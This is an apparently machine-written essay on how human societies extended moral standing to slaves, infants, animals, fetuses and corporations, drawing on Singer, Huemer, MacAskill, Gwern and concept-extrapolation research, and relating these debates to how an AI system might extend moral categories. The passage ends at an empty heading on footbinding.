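# How humans extended moral standing to new kinds of beings, and what this suggests about AI

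## What it means to extend a moral category to new cases

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that harming it without good reason wrongs it, whatever its owner or relatives think. Almost everyone today accepts that adult humans have moral standing. But many societies have denied it, or granted only a reduced form, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* recounts. People still disagree about animals and human fetuses, and some now ask whether AI systems have moral standing.

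In each of these disagreements, people have learned a category, such as "person" or "being whose suffering counts", from undisputed members, and must decide whether it covers a new case that resembles those members in some ways and differs in others. An AI system that has learned the word "harm" from human examples will eventually face a similar task when it meets a situation unlike any of them, and what it does will depend on how it extends the word. Humans have been extending such words for centuries and have left records of the results.

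### Standing, concern and legal personhood

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a being to count "for its own sake." For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare that results, a being has standing if its pleasures and pains must be included in the total. Non-utilitarians think there are reasons to act for a being's sake that come before any total and may conflict with it, and that anyone who ignores these reasons wrongs the being. Utilitarians can also say that a being is wronged, if they hold that we owe it inclusion in the total. Philosophers also disagree about what a being needs to have standing. The more widely held answer, according to *Artificial Persons* (2026), is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though the philosopher David Chalmers and some others argue that consciousness without any such feeling would be enough.

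The words "for its own sake" matter because people often protect a thing for other reasons. Kant thought animals lack standing, but he opposed cruelty to them because he thought a person who mistreats animals may develop habits that lead to mistreating people. So a law against animal cruelty is, by itself, weak evidence that the legislators who passed it granted animals standing.

Whether people grant a being standing is a separate question from how much they care about it. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* gives three reasons someone might care more about one being than another: it may have a greater capacity for welfare, a higher moral status, or a higher probability of having standing at all. These reasons are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-four chance that fish are sentient, and would give a sentient fish's pain the same weight as a human's. Her neighbour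 is certain that fish are sentient but gives their pain a quarter of the weight of a human's. Multiplying probability by weight gives 0.25 for both, and they may well vote the same way on every fishing bill. But proof that fish feel pain would raise her figure to 1 and leave his at 0.25.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the related mistake of inferring a being's moral status from the strength of our reasons for helping it. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who agree on little else here, both hold that death is a far smaller loss to most animals than to an ordinary adult human. If so, we have much more reason to save the human than to save a rabbit, even if the two have the same status.

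Singer popularized the image of a moral circle, the set of beings that a person or society treats as having moral standing. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he described concern as having spread from the family and the tribe to the nation and the race, and argued that it should keep spreading until it reaches every being whose welfare our actions can affect. Because a circle divides beings into those inside and those outside, the image leaves out degrees of concern and doubt about who qualifies. It also suggests that a person's concern extends equally far along every dimension. Convergence Analysis lists some twenty dimensions along which concern might vary, including species, intelligence, cuteness, physical distance, distance in time and whether one eats the creature, and points out that the same person can reach far along one and hardly at all along another. Someone may care about every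 animal alive but very little about people in the year 3000. Someone else may include farm animals but exclude criminals, which one would not expect from a circle drawn around the self. The image also doesn't distinguish belief from conduct, although many people think that pigs matter and still eat them.

Law has its own category, legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties. A being can have it with or without moral standing. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) treats moral status and legal agency as logically independent. In most jurisdictions animals may have moral status but lack legal agency, while corporations everywhere have legal agency without moral status. The law also distinguishes among humans. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) separates active legal persons, who can legally run their own affairs and are held responsible for them, from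 passive ones such as infants, whose rights others must administer. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War lacked the capacity for rights and could not make an enforceable contract, for example, although Kurki adds that many scholars find the legal position of slaves less clear-cut than people sometimes suppose.

Enslaved people had moral standing, and the law was wrong to deny it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues more generally that a state can refuse to recognise someone or withdraw recognition already given, but it "cannot unmake personhood". This matters when reading the history of moral change in statutes and court rulings, because a change in the law may follow a change in moral belief, precede it, or be unrelated to it.

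### How a concept splinters

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before leading a company called Aligned AI, calls the general problem model splintering. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means applying a concept learned from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates both with the concept of death. According to the primer, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because whenever the heart stopped, the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start another in its place. A police robot with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who were out of bed the next day. Doctors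 switched to defining death as brain death, and they will have to change the definition again if someone learns to rebuild brains.

The example depends on a general claim about concepts. Franklin and colleagues hold that, outside mathematics, a human concept is a label for a bundle of correlated features, and that the label stops working well when the features are no longer correlated. Armstrong states this mathematically in *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides on extending moral categories. A model of the world consists of a set of features, a set of possible situations described by those features, and a probability distribution over the situations. In the old model of death, "heart stopped, patient later recovers" had a probability close to zero, and nobody needed a rule for it. In the new model, the same combination has a substantial probability because surgeons cause it deliberately.

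Moral outlooks can also diverge. According to the slides, moralities based on honour, shame, guilt and law reach many of the same conclusions using concepts that do not translate into each other. Two people might therefore agree about every case in their village, then discover when they face an unfamiliar kind of case that they never had the same concept.

Sometimes there is one obvious way to extend a concept. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that physicists had no real choice about how to carry the older notion of energy into relativity. But the everyday notion of temperature, as in "it's hot today", has been extended in at least two ways. One is a quantity in physics, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the other is the feeling of warmth that neuroscientists study.

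Extending a concept requires generating candidate extensions and then choosing among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows how a machine can do both. Its running example is an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could sort these photographs perfectly by looking at either the animal or the background, and ordinary training learns only whichever rule is easier. Lee and colleagues instead train a network with several outputs, or heads. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly, but the training also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions about unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used. The predictions need to be independent because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be relying on the same feature. A person then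 labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the head that does best on them is kept. One picture of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the two rules. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, this method did better with four such labels than two standard ways of retraining a model did with 128.

The difficulty with moral categories is choosing between possible extensions. Anyone who can recognise a cow can label the cow in the desert without first deciding which of the two rules is right. In a disputed moral case, the people who might supply the label are the ones who disagree, and Armstrong, for one, does not believe there is a "true essence of human value" against which to check their answers. Armstrong's fallback is to keep several extensions and act so that the outcome is not very bad under any of them. Filan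 objected that two extensions might require exactly opposite things, and Armstrong conceded that the method does poorly when values are strictly opposed.

Armstrong is fairly hopeful about the human record. Armstrong says "all men are created equal" led to votes for women by a "relatively straight line" through history and morality, although the men who signed that sentence did not intend women to vote. That may be so, but almost any moral change looks direct in hindsight. Armstrong also cautions that if people discarded the idea of legal equality and rebuilt something from raw human urges towards fairness, they might not get anything very close to it.

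### Sixteen kinds of being

People can agree on many cases of moral standing without settling the rest. Suppose we describe beings by four yes-or-no features: whether they are human, have been born, are sentient and can reason. This gives 2^4 = 16 kinds of being. A rule for moral standing includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. If everyone agrees about ten of the kinds, 2^6 = 64 rules still fit, because each of the other six kinds could be included or excluded.

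All 64 rules fit the ten settled cases, but they split evenly on each of the six remaining kinds, with 32 including it and 32 excluding it. A vote among the rules would therefore always tie, and studying the settled cases more closely would not help choose between them. This problem, in which several rules fit all the known cases but disagree about new ones, is called underdetermination.

To judge kinds it has no labels for, a learner needs an assumption that the labels don't contain. Suppose a learner considers only rules based on a single feature, such as "all and only sentient beings". With four features, it has ten rules to choose from, counting the reversed versions and the two rules that admit everything or nothing. Any two of these rules agree about at most eight of the sixteen kinds, so at most one rule can fit ten labels. If one does, the learner will classify the other six kinds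 with complete confidence, which comes entirely from the decision to consider only single features. A philosopher who says that only sentience matters has made a similar decision and may have excellent reasons for it, but those reasons must go beyond the rule's fit with the cases.

In 2014 a New York court refused legal personhood to a chimpanzee, reasoning that legal persons have both rights and duties and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki notes that many of the scholars the court cited hold that either rights or duties are enough. Both definitions include an ordinary adult, but they give different results for a chimpanzee or a baby. The baby's status is already settled. Critics quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) pointed out that infants and people in a coma remain persons even though they bear no duties. This is a good argument against the court's rule, but it does not show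 that chimpanzees are persons, because a rule that admits only humans and human organisations would also include babies.

Underdetermination can also go unnoticed for a long time. Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same in practice if they agree on every case in the new batch, so the 64 rules may reduce to fewer distinct ones. If only two of the six unlabelled kinds ever turn up, there are four possible patterns of answers, and if none turns up there is one. Armstrong gives a similar explanation for why human rights have spread relatively easily. The line between humans and everything else happens to be clear, and the fiercest fights are about fetuses and embryos, where it isn't. Armstrong told AXRP that human rights would have been a more complicated idea if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. People would then have had to deal with a gap that the concept already has.

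### Cases that arrive one at a time

The order in which labels were assigned didn't matter in the example of the sixteen kinds, but it often does. Suppose we place beings on a line according to how much they differ from a case that everyone includes. That case is a precedent at 0, and a case that everyone excludes is a precedent at 10. Each new case gets the same treatment as its nearest precedent and then becomes a precedent itself. Two new cases then arise, one at 4 and one at 6.

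| Which comes first | Decision on the first arrival | Decision on the second arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 before 4 | 6 is 4 steps from the excluded case and 6 from the included one: out | 4 is 2 steps from the newly excluded 6 and 4 from the included case at 0: out | both out |
| 4 before 6 | 4 is 4 steps from the included case and 6 from the excluded one: in | 6 is 2 steps from the newly included 4 and 4 from the excluded case at 10: in | both in |

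Both rows have the same beings and the same rule, but the results differ because of path dependence, which means that the result depends on the order of the cases as well as on what they are. This happens here without anyone making an error or changing their mind. It also doesn't require underdetermination, since the nearest-precedent rule gives a definite answer at every step. It happens because deciders treat past decisions as fixed points. Judges who compared every newcomer only with the original cases at 0 and 10 would let in 4 and keep out 6 in either order. If they instead compared each newcomer with the average position of each group, the second arrival would fall exactly halfway between the two averages, whichever case it was.

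Speakers seem to follow something like the nearest-precedent rule when they extend words. *Predicting emergent linguistic compositions through time* (2021) describes a theory called chaining, in which speakers attach each new item to the closest thing a word already covers. Over time the category forms a chain whose ends may have little in common. In common law the practice is explicit, because courts give weight to earlier decisions. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* sorts theories of path dependence into three strands, which concern increasing returns, evolution and sequencing. The example of 4 and 6 belongs to the sequencing strand.

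Historians and economists use "path dependence" loosely, but *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page 2005) makes a distinction that matters for moral history. It reserves the term for processes in which the order of past events affects what happens next. If only the collection of past events matters, regardless of order, Page calls the process "phat" dependent. An example is the standard textbook model, in which you repeatedly draw a ball from an urn and put it back with another of the same colour. The chances on the next draw depend on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, but not on the order. So evidence that a society's early decisions influenced its later ones doesn't establish that the order of those decisions mattered.

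Page also distinguishes history's effect on the next outcome from its effect on the long run. History can affect every outcome along the way without changing the long-run result. Suppose the judges in the example go back after fifty years and measure 4 and 6 against the original precedents. They will then admit 4 and exclude 6, and the order of arrival will have affected two generations and nobody afterwards. Real precedent lies somewhere in between, since courts rely on old decisions but occasionally overturn them. Evidence that order mattered at the time is fairly easy to find, but most claims about the fragility of moral progress need evidence that it would have continued to matter, which is much harder to find.

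A third idea is contingency. An outcome is contingent if it would have happened much later, or not at all, had earlier events gone differently. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) use this idea to assess how much difference a decision makes in the long run. They divide the value of a feature of the world into its significance (the average value it adds per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts), then ask how much of that value depended on the decision. For example, a reform's value depended very little on the decision if the reform would have happened five years later anyway.

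If a third new case is added to the line at 1, it will be included whatever order 1, 4 and 6 arrive in, because the included precedent is one step away and nothing else is closer than three. Its inclusion is therefore not contingent, even though the process that produced it is path-dependent. The inclusion of 6 is contingent, because 6 would be excluded if 4 came later or never came. Page mentions a similar decision: once a government provides social security for the old, extending it to orphans and the infirm costs less and is politically easier. Underdetermination is distinct from path dependence, and it need not lead to contingency either. If every learner had the same strong preference for simple rules, they might all pick the same rule out of the 64, in any order and in any century.

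### Five histories and three views

We may learn something about how a learner extends moral concepts to new cases from five human histories. Societies differ from machine learners in ways that limit the comparison, but they have extended such concepts repeatedly and with high stakes.

Slaveholding societies treated human beings as property, and the end of slavery is the best-known candidate for a moral change that might never have happened. Infants were already persons in law when doctors changed how they treated infants' pain, so that change depended largely on a question of fact. The protection animals have gained varies greatly by species and by how people use them. Legislators with the same biological facts about fetuses have written opposite laws. Corporations are a useful check on the other cases because they acquired legal rights though nobody thinks they feel anything, so sympathy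 with their suffering cannot explain why the category widened to include them.

One view is that people extend moral standing in response to reasons and evidence, so societies that start with very different views should come to agree more as they learn and argue. The main rival view is that the result depends on accident and the order of events, as with the cases at 4 and 6, so a different history could have led us to grant standing to different beings. A third view is that the old concept does not settle new cases, a feature the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture", so people who know all the same facts and past usage must still decide, and may reasonably decide differently.

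## The view that moral standing spreads as reasons and evidence accumulate

In the example of the sixteen kinds of being, 64 rules fitted everything that people agreed on, so people could not use the agreed cases to choose between them. Philosophers who think that moral standing spreads through reasoning believe that people can choose by asking which rules can be defended, since anyone who draws a boundary may have to defend it to others and most boundaries have no good defence.

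### From nuts to strangers

The best-known version of this idea is in Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with animals that help their kin and those who help them in return. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself, but once early humans could talk, they could ask each other for explanations. Singer imagines a woman who takes nuts that another member of the tribe has gathered but lets nobody take hers. If the others ask what the difference is, she needs a reason that the whole group could accept, not just that she gains in one case and loses in the other. She might say that great warriors deserve more nuts. Singer admits this may be a pretext, but it commits her to giving the same share to any equally good warrior, and to taking fewer nuts herself when her skill declines.

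For a long time, people probably accepted "it is customary" as reason enough for what they did. Custom loses some of its authority when people learn that others live differently. Singer retells Herodotus' story of the Persian king Darius, who found that no amount of money would persuade Greeks to eat their dead fathers, and that Indians were horrified at the idea of burning theirs. Eventually someone like Socrates asks what justifies the customs.

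Singer's answer is the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests the same weight whoever has them. He reaches it by elimination. If someone defends a rival principle, such as "never lie", because everyone will be better off, then their defense already rests on everyone's interests. If they simply like the rule, that is one preference among many and should get no more weight than any other of equal strength. The remaining possibility is that the rule is true independently of what anyone wants, but Singer thought in 1981 that nobody had given a plausible account of such truths.

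So far the reasoning applies only within the tribe, whose members could still agree to rob their neighbours. Singer replies that the same reasoning applies between societies. If I cannot defend an act within my tribe merely by saying that it benefits me or my village rather than you or yours, I cannot defend an act to another society merely by saying that it benefits mine. Singer argues in the same way against stopping at the human species. He does stop at sentience, because a being that feels nothing has no interests to weigh. He writes that imagining oneself in the position of a tree "yields a perfect blank".

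Singer compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first cut notches in sticks to keep count did not know they had started towards irrational numbers, but sharing out nuts leads to fractions, and measuring land eventually leads to the square root of two. Historical accident determined when and where people made each discovery, but not what they discovered. Singer thinks ethics develops in a similar way, so he can accept that the timing of moral change depends heavily on accident.

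The argument is weakest where it moves from one's own group to outsiders. A patriot can say that everyone should favour their own society. This rule is impartial in form, and Singer observes that ethical systems everywhere treat duties to kin in much this way. Consistency alone therefore doesn't refute the patriot. The principle of equal consideration would, but it depends on the argument by elimination, and Singer has become less sure of one part of that argument, writing in the preface to the 2011 edition that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics. If there are such truths, "favour your own" might be one of them, and Singer would have to show that it isn't. Still, the patriot's rule is compatible with giving foreigners moral standing, and it is far from the outlook of the Assyrian kings, who boasted in stone carvings of torturing their enemies.

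People can also understand an argument and not act on it. Singer notes that 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them undoubtedly reasoned at least as well as some of the donors. He expects reasoning to change what groups publicly accept more than what individuals do, and he cites *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racial attitudes. Myrdal observed that people in moral arguments keep appealing to values that cover all human beings, because every group shares those values. The more people argue in public, the harder it becomes to maintain a local exception to them. Myrdal wrote this about two decades before the main victories of the civil rights movement, so it is more impressive than an explanation after the fact.

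### A trend in one direction

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. His opponents say that our moral beliefs come from emotions, genes and culture, none of which is a reliable guide to moral truth. Huemer replies that these influences cannot explain why the world has become more liberal. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

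Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Opinion also turned against torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting. Huemer doubts that these changes are random drift, because they went in the same direction for centuries, reached nearly every society and fit together. Someone who knew only that people had turned against slavery could have guessed that they would also turn against torture.

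Genes change too slowly to explain the spread of moral standing. When American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, no gene for racism disappeared from the population. Economic explanations do better, but each covers only one issue. Perhaps slavery declined because it suits farms better than factories. Women's suffrage and the decline of torture would then each need their own explanation, and it would be a coincidence that all three changes went in the same direction.

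Huemer's own explanation is that people have a weak ability to recognise moral truths, which their biases often overwhelm. In any generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and recognise slightly more of these truths, but they rarely get far ahead. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Reformers still tend to have better arguments and more influential jobs than their opponents, and the next generation can build on their progress. Slavery's injustice could therefore help to explain its abolition without literally causing anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust, then slavery's injustice made abolition likely.

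The argument depends mostly on the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and Huemer's mechanism only partly supports it. Better arguments help true beliefs spread, but people in influential jobs can spread their beliefs whether or not they are true. The trend is also only loosely connected with moral standing, because falling murder rates and the spread of democracy largely concern how to treat people who already had some standing. Since liberalism in Huemer's sense is about persons, its success is little help in deciding whether animals or fetuses should gain standing next.

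### Whether concern spills over

Liberal reforms would be better evidence about the next case if granting standing to one group made people more willing to grant it to another. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that it does. Their historical evidence is largely about people who were ahead of their time on several issues. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery, supported the equality of women and thought that animals mattered. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. These cases are striking, but they leave out reformers who took up only one cause.

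The psychological studies that Anthis and Paez cite are mostly correlational. Researchers typically measure people's attitudes by asking how far they agree with various statements, then check whether people who score high on one attitude also score high on another. These attitudes include speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Caviola, Everett and Faber found that speciesism is stable, varies a good deal between people, and correlates with other prejudices. Costello and Hodson found that belief in a hierarchical divide between humans and animals predicted greater racial prejudice in both children and adults. Crimston and colleagues measured how much moral concern people have for different kinds of being, and found that people with wider concern were more willing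 to sacrifice their own and their group's interests to help others. People usually had the most concern for family and friends and less concern for villains than for plants, with villains ranked last.

These results fit spillover, but we would also see them if a preference for hierarchy produced both contempt for foreigners and indifference to pigs. They also compare different people, whereas the historical claim is about how a society changes. An experiment that raised people's concern for one group and then measured their concern for another would be better evidence. Anthis and Paez call for more research and don't regard expansion as inevitable.

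### Inclusion as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell suggest that exclusive morality, which reserves full concern for one's own group, is a response to signs of danger during development. They compare it to the spines and helmets that some species of water flea grow only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only in dangerous water. Similarly, people tend to develop exclusive morality when they grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce food. When those signs are weak, a group that treats every stranger as an enemy loses trade, marriages and allies. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and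 prosperous.

Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has stated in advance which offers to accept. If the offer falls short, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Fincher and Thornhill found that bias towards one's own group is stronger in places with more infectious disease. Since places with working markets also tend to have better medicine and more schools, it is hard to know which matters most. Markets also reward people for being fair to trading partners, so they may not explain moral concern for a calf or a newborn baby, which has nothing to trade.

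On this account, safety and wealth are necessary but not sufficient. People also need arguments, evidence and ways of spreading them. British abolitionists, for example, had the printing press and a literate public. Attitudes can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell attribute the honour culture of the American South to settlers from lawless herding country, where a reputation for violence protected a man's livestock. That culture persisted long after the South had police.

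Huemer rejects a related hypothesis, that our genes make us liberal when we are secure and illiberal when we are not. He sees no reason why natural selection would have favoured such genes, and he points out that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell have an answer to the first point, since early humans who could cooperate with outsiders when it was safe would have done better than humans who never could. They also don't claim that security is enough to make people inclusive, so the example of the aristocrats doesn't count against their view. Their account challenges Huemer's because it offers a common cause for changes that he thought would otherwise be a coincidence. If many countries became safer and richer over the same few centuries, their people may have become more receptive to several liberal reforms at once, whether or not those reforms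 were objectively right. It is less clear why greater security would lead people to include animals but not, say, rivers. Singer's argument about interests seems more useful for explaining that.

The account also implies that gains can reverse. If the threat returns, the exclusive attitudes should return too, and Buchanan and Powell argue that merely believing in a threat is enough. Nazi propaganda depicted Jews as rats and bacilli, and the propaganda behind the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell take this as a sign that people already believed human beings as such deserve some consideration, since otherwise nobody would have needed to persuade them that the victims were less than human. The propagandists could leave that belief unchallenged and lie about whether the victims were fully human.

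### What the view predicts

If reasoning drives the extension of moral standing, people in different places should reach similar conclusions independently, as mathematicians sometimes have. Singer's main example is the Golden Rule, versions of which appear in the teaching of Confucius and Rabbi Hillel and in the *Mahabharata*. But the rule doesn't specify which others it covers. According to Buchanan and Powell, a manual in Nazi Germany instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule and to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Finding the same rule in several traditions is therefore weaker evidence than finding that they independently gave it the same wide scope.

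On this view, people should also change their minds when they learn relevant facts. Scientists have done so about animals. Around 1981, the biologist Donald Griffin was widely dismissed merely for discussing animal awareness, but in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the neurological basis for consciousness. Behaviour has changed much less. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. A defender of this view can reply that habit is slowing the change, but that reply becomes less convincing with every decade of little change.

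Finally, if this view is right, reversals should be rare or short. On Buchanan and Powell's version, they should follow real or imagined threats. Singer gives a small example of a temporary reversal in inheritance law. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The revolutionary National Assembly ended this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon restored it for foreigners whose own countries did not grant reciprocal rights, and in 1819 France removed that restriction too. One law in one country proves little, and critics reply that the moral circle has also narrowed in lasting ways.

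A more serious problem is that countries are not independent pieces of evidence. If one empire outlaws slavery in thirty territories, a chart of abolition dates will show thirty places turning against slavery, although only one government made a decision. Other countries may have copied their laws from powerful neighbours to gain trade or prestige. Much of the trend Huemer points to might therefore come from a few changes of mind that spread through conquest and imitation.

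Huemer could reply that knowledge of the Earth's age also spread by contact. Most societies didn't work it out themselves but accepted it once they encountered the theory and the evidence, which is no reason to doubt it. He could add that copying explains how values spread, but not why liberal values spread so widely when conquerors had been exporting illiberal ones for millennia. This is a fair answer to the objection that societies imitated one another, at least where people heard the arguments and found them convincing. It is a weaker answer where values spread by conquest, because a colony that changes its laws under orders provides no evidence that the new laws are right. The laws a colony keeps after independence are more informative. Slavery remains illegal in every former colony, although international pressure may be part of the reason.

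Singer expects rational, social beings anywhere, even "in some remote galaxy", to tend towards impartiality. If he is right, a capable AI that learned to care about humans and had to justify its conduct to others should eventually reason its way past the boundaries in the examples it learned from, and extend moral standing to every being it has good reason to think sentient.

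## The view that the outcome depended on accidents and on order

In Singer's comparison with an escalator, accident can decide when people reach a moral conclusion, but not which conclusion they reach. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks accident can decide both. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Will MacAskill* that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed.

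### Why values may be more accidental than machines

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill judges events by their significance, persistence and contingency. An event can score high on one and low on another. Hunters killed off the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago, and the loss may last until the end of the universe. But MacAskill guesses that the loss was not very contingent, because other hunters would probably have killed them off later. *Jane Eyre* was highly contingent, since nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

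MacAskill and colleagues quantify this. Suppose a campaign wins a ban on a cruel practice. The ban lasts T years, of which ΔT are due to the campaign, and those extra years add a total value of ΔV. Significance is then ΔV/ΔT, persistence is T and contingency is ΔT/T, and their product is ΔV. If the ban lasts 1,000 years but would have come a century later without the campaign, contingency is 0.1 and the campaign is worth 100 years of the ban. If the ban lasts 10,000 years instead, contingency falls to 0.01 and the campaign is still worth 100 years. The campaign gets credit for all 10,000 years only if nobody else would ever have won the ban.

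MacAskill thinks technologies usually have low contingency because they bring economic gains. If only one of a thousand equal-sized economies grows, at 2 per cent a year, after about 350 years it is larger than all the others combined. So in the long run it hardly matters which society first adopts a useful machine. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug is sometimes credited with saving a billion lives. Applying the same reasoning, MacAskill told Patel that other people would have made similar advances soon after Borlaug, so the number of lives that depended on him may be in the tens of millions.

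A society that cares about the suffering of fish has no such advantage over one that doesn't. When several customs serve a society equally well, which one it adopts can depend on accident, and the result may matter enormously to beings outside the competition. MacAskill's example is that Hindus and Buddhists came to show moral integrity by giving up meat. Some other form of self-denial, such as celibacy, might have shown it just as well without helping animals.

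This argument doesn't cover every value. If societies that treat people as equals also tend to grow richer, competition will spread equality. The case for contingency is therefore strongest for beings whose treatment has little effect on a society's wealth or power.

Singer could reply that the demand for consistency does for morality what competition does for technology. MacAskill doubts that this demand is strong enough, because people tolerate many inconsistencies. Most countries allow alcohol and tobacco but ban other drugs. People are outraged by cruelty to a dog but eat pigs from factory farms. They regard flogging as a violation of human rights, though some prisoners might prefer it to years in a cell. Anyone can think of explanations for these differences, which is partly why they last so long. MacAskill told Patel that the best arguments do influence what people believe, but that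 they are "a weak force".

If arguments are weak, much may depend on what happens first. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists the claim behind this metaphor, "early plasticity, later rigidity", as one of the book's contentious claims. MacAskill suggested to Patel that if India had industrialised before Western Europe, there might be no large-scale factory farming. This is a guess, and it assumes that Indian attitudes to animals would have survived the arrival of cheap meat. But it illustrates how the order in which countries industrialised could have affected the way people treat billions of animals.

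The same reasoning offers a rival explanation of the liberal reforms that Huemer thought too coherent to be a coincidence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, suggests that all these reforms may have come from the spread of one set of liberal values, and that a different set could easily have spread instead. If the Industrial Revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and a historian there could describe equally steady progress towards them. This would explain why the reforms fit together without assuming that they are right, but separate evidence is needed to show that the spread of liberal values was an accident.

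### What the circle has lost

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that the moral circle has grown at all. *The Narrowing Circle* argues that stories of moral progress count the gains and leave out the losses. Such a history would make the circle seem to grow steadily even if it gained or lost members by coin toss.

Gwern's main examples are gods and the dead. The ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state. When a messenger reported that the god Pan had stopped him on the road to complain of neglect, the legislators listened and made amends. Greek and Roman families valued their land partly because their ancestors were buried in it, and people in several ancient societies fitted graves with tubes to feed the dead. Much later, people dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and burned them as fuel or ground them into paint. In 1379 the bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford,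 largely so that its members would pray for his soul for ever, and he provided for ten chaplains. By the time Richard Dawkins described the arrangement in *The God Delusion*, the college had one chaplain and the prayers for Wykeham had fallen to two a year.

An obvious reply is that people's beliefs about what exists have changed, but their moral principles have not. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, made this point about witches. We stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, and Lewis saw no moral advance in that. Nobody would call a man humane for not setting mousetraps if he believed his house had no mice. Likewise, an atheist who ignores Apollo has not excluded anyone, because he doesn't think Apollo exists.

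If this reply is right, people who still believe in a being should still defer to it. Gwern thinks they mostly don't. Icelanders sometimes delay construction to let elves move out, but they still build. In the Acts of the Apostles, Ananias and his wife Sapphira sell some land, secretly keep part of the money from the early church, and fall dead. Yet Gwern knows of no Christian society that has made it a crime to keep one's savings. Everyday reliance on the supernatural, such as trial by ordeal, was also declining well before the scientific revolution.

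These examples are weaker than they look. Gwern suspects that many believers don't really believe, in which case their beliefs have changed. A defender of Lewis can't rely on this reply too heavily, because it becomes impossible to refute if all neglect counts as proof of disbelief. Believers may also have changed their minds about what their god wants. And much ancient piety may never have granted the gods moral standing. Gwern describes sacrifices as a way of bribing oracles, and a city that sacrifices to Apollo in exchange for good advice need not care about him for his own sake.

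The dead are a harder case for Lewis's reply, because nobody doubts that Wykeham existed or that he paid. People who stop believing in purgatory will think that prayers do him no good, but that doesn't explain why breaking a bargain with him no longer seems to wrong him. The law also limits wishes with no religious content. English common law forbids wills and trusts that would run indefinitely, and when Peter Thellusson tried to tie up his fortune for distant descendants, lawyers fought over the estate for 62 years. Still, courts enforce most wills, and a judge who limits a dead man's control of his property may be weighing his wishes against the interests of the living. The dead seem to have lost some, but not all, of their standing.

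Lewis's reply also creates a problem for people who believe in expansion. If losing regard for a being because of a new factual belief isn't moral decline, then gaining regard for that reason isn't moral progress. Someone who starts to care about fish after learning that they feel pain hasn't changed their moral principle. Believers in expansion could instead count only sentient beings, so that gods and graves never qualified. That rule may well be right, but adopting it before looking at the record excludes most of Gwern's losses by assumption.

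### Footbinding

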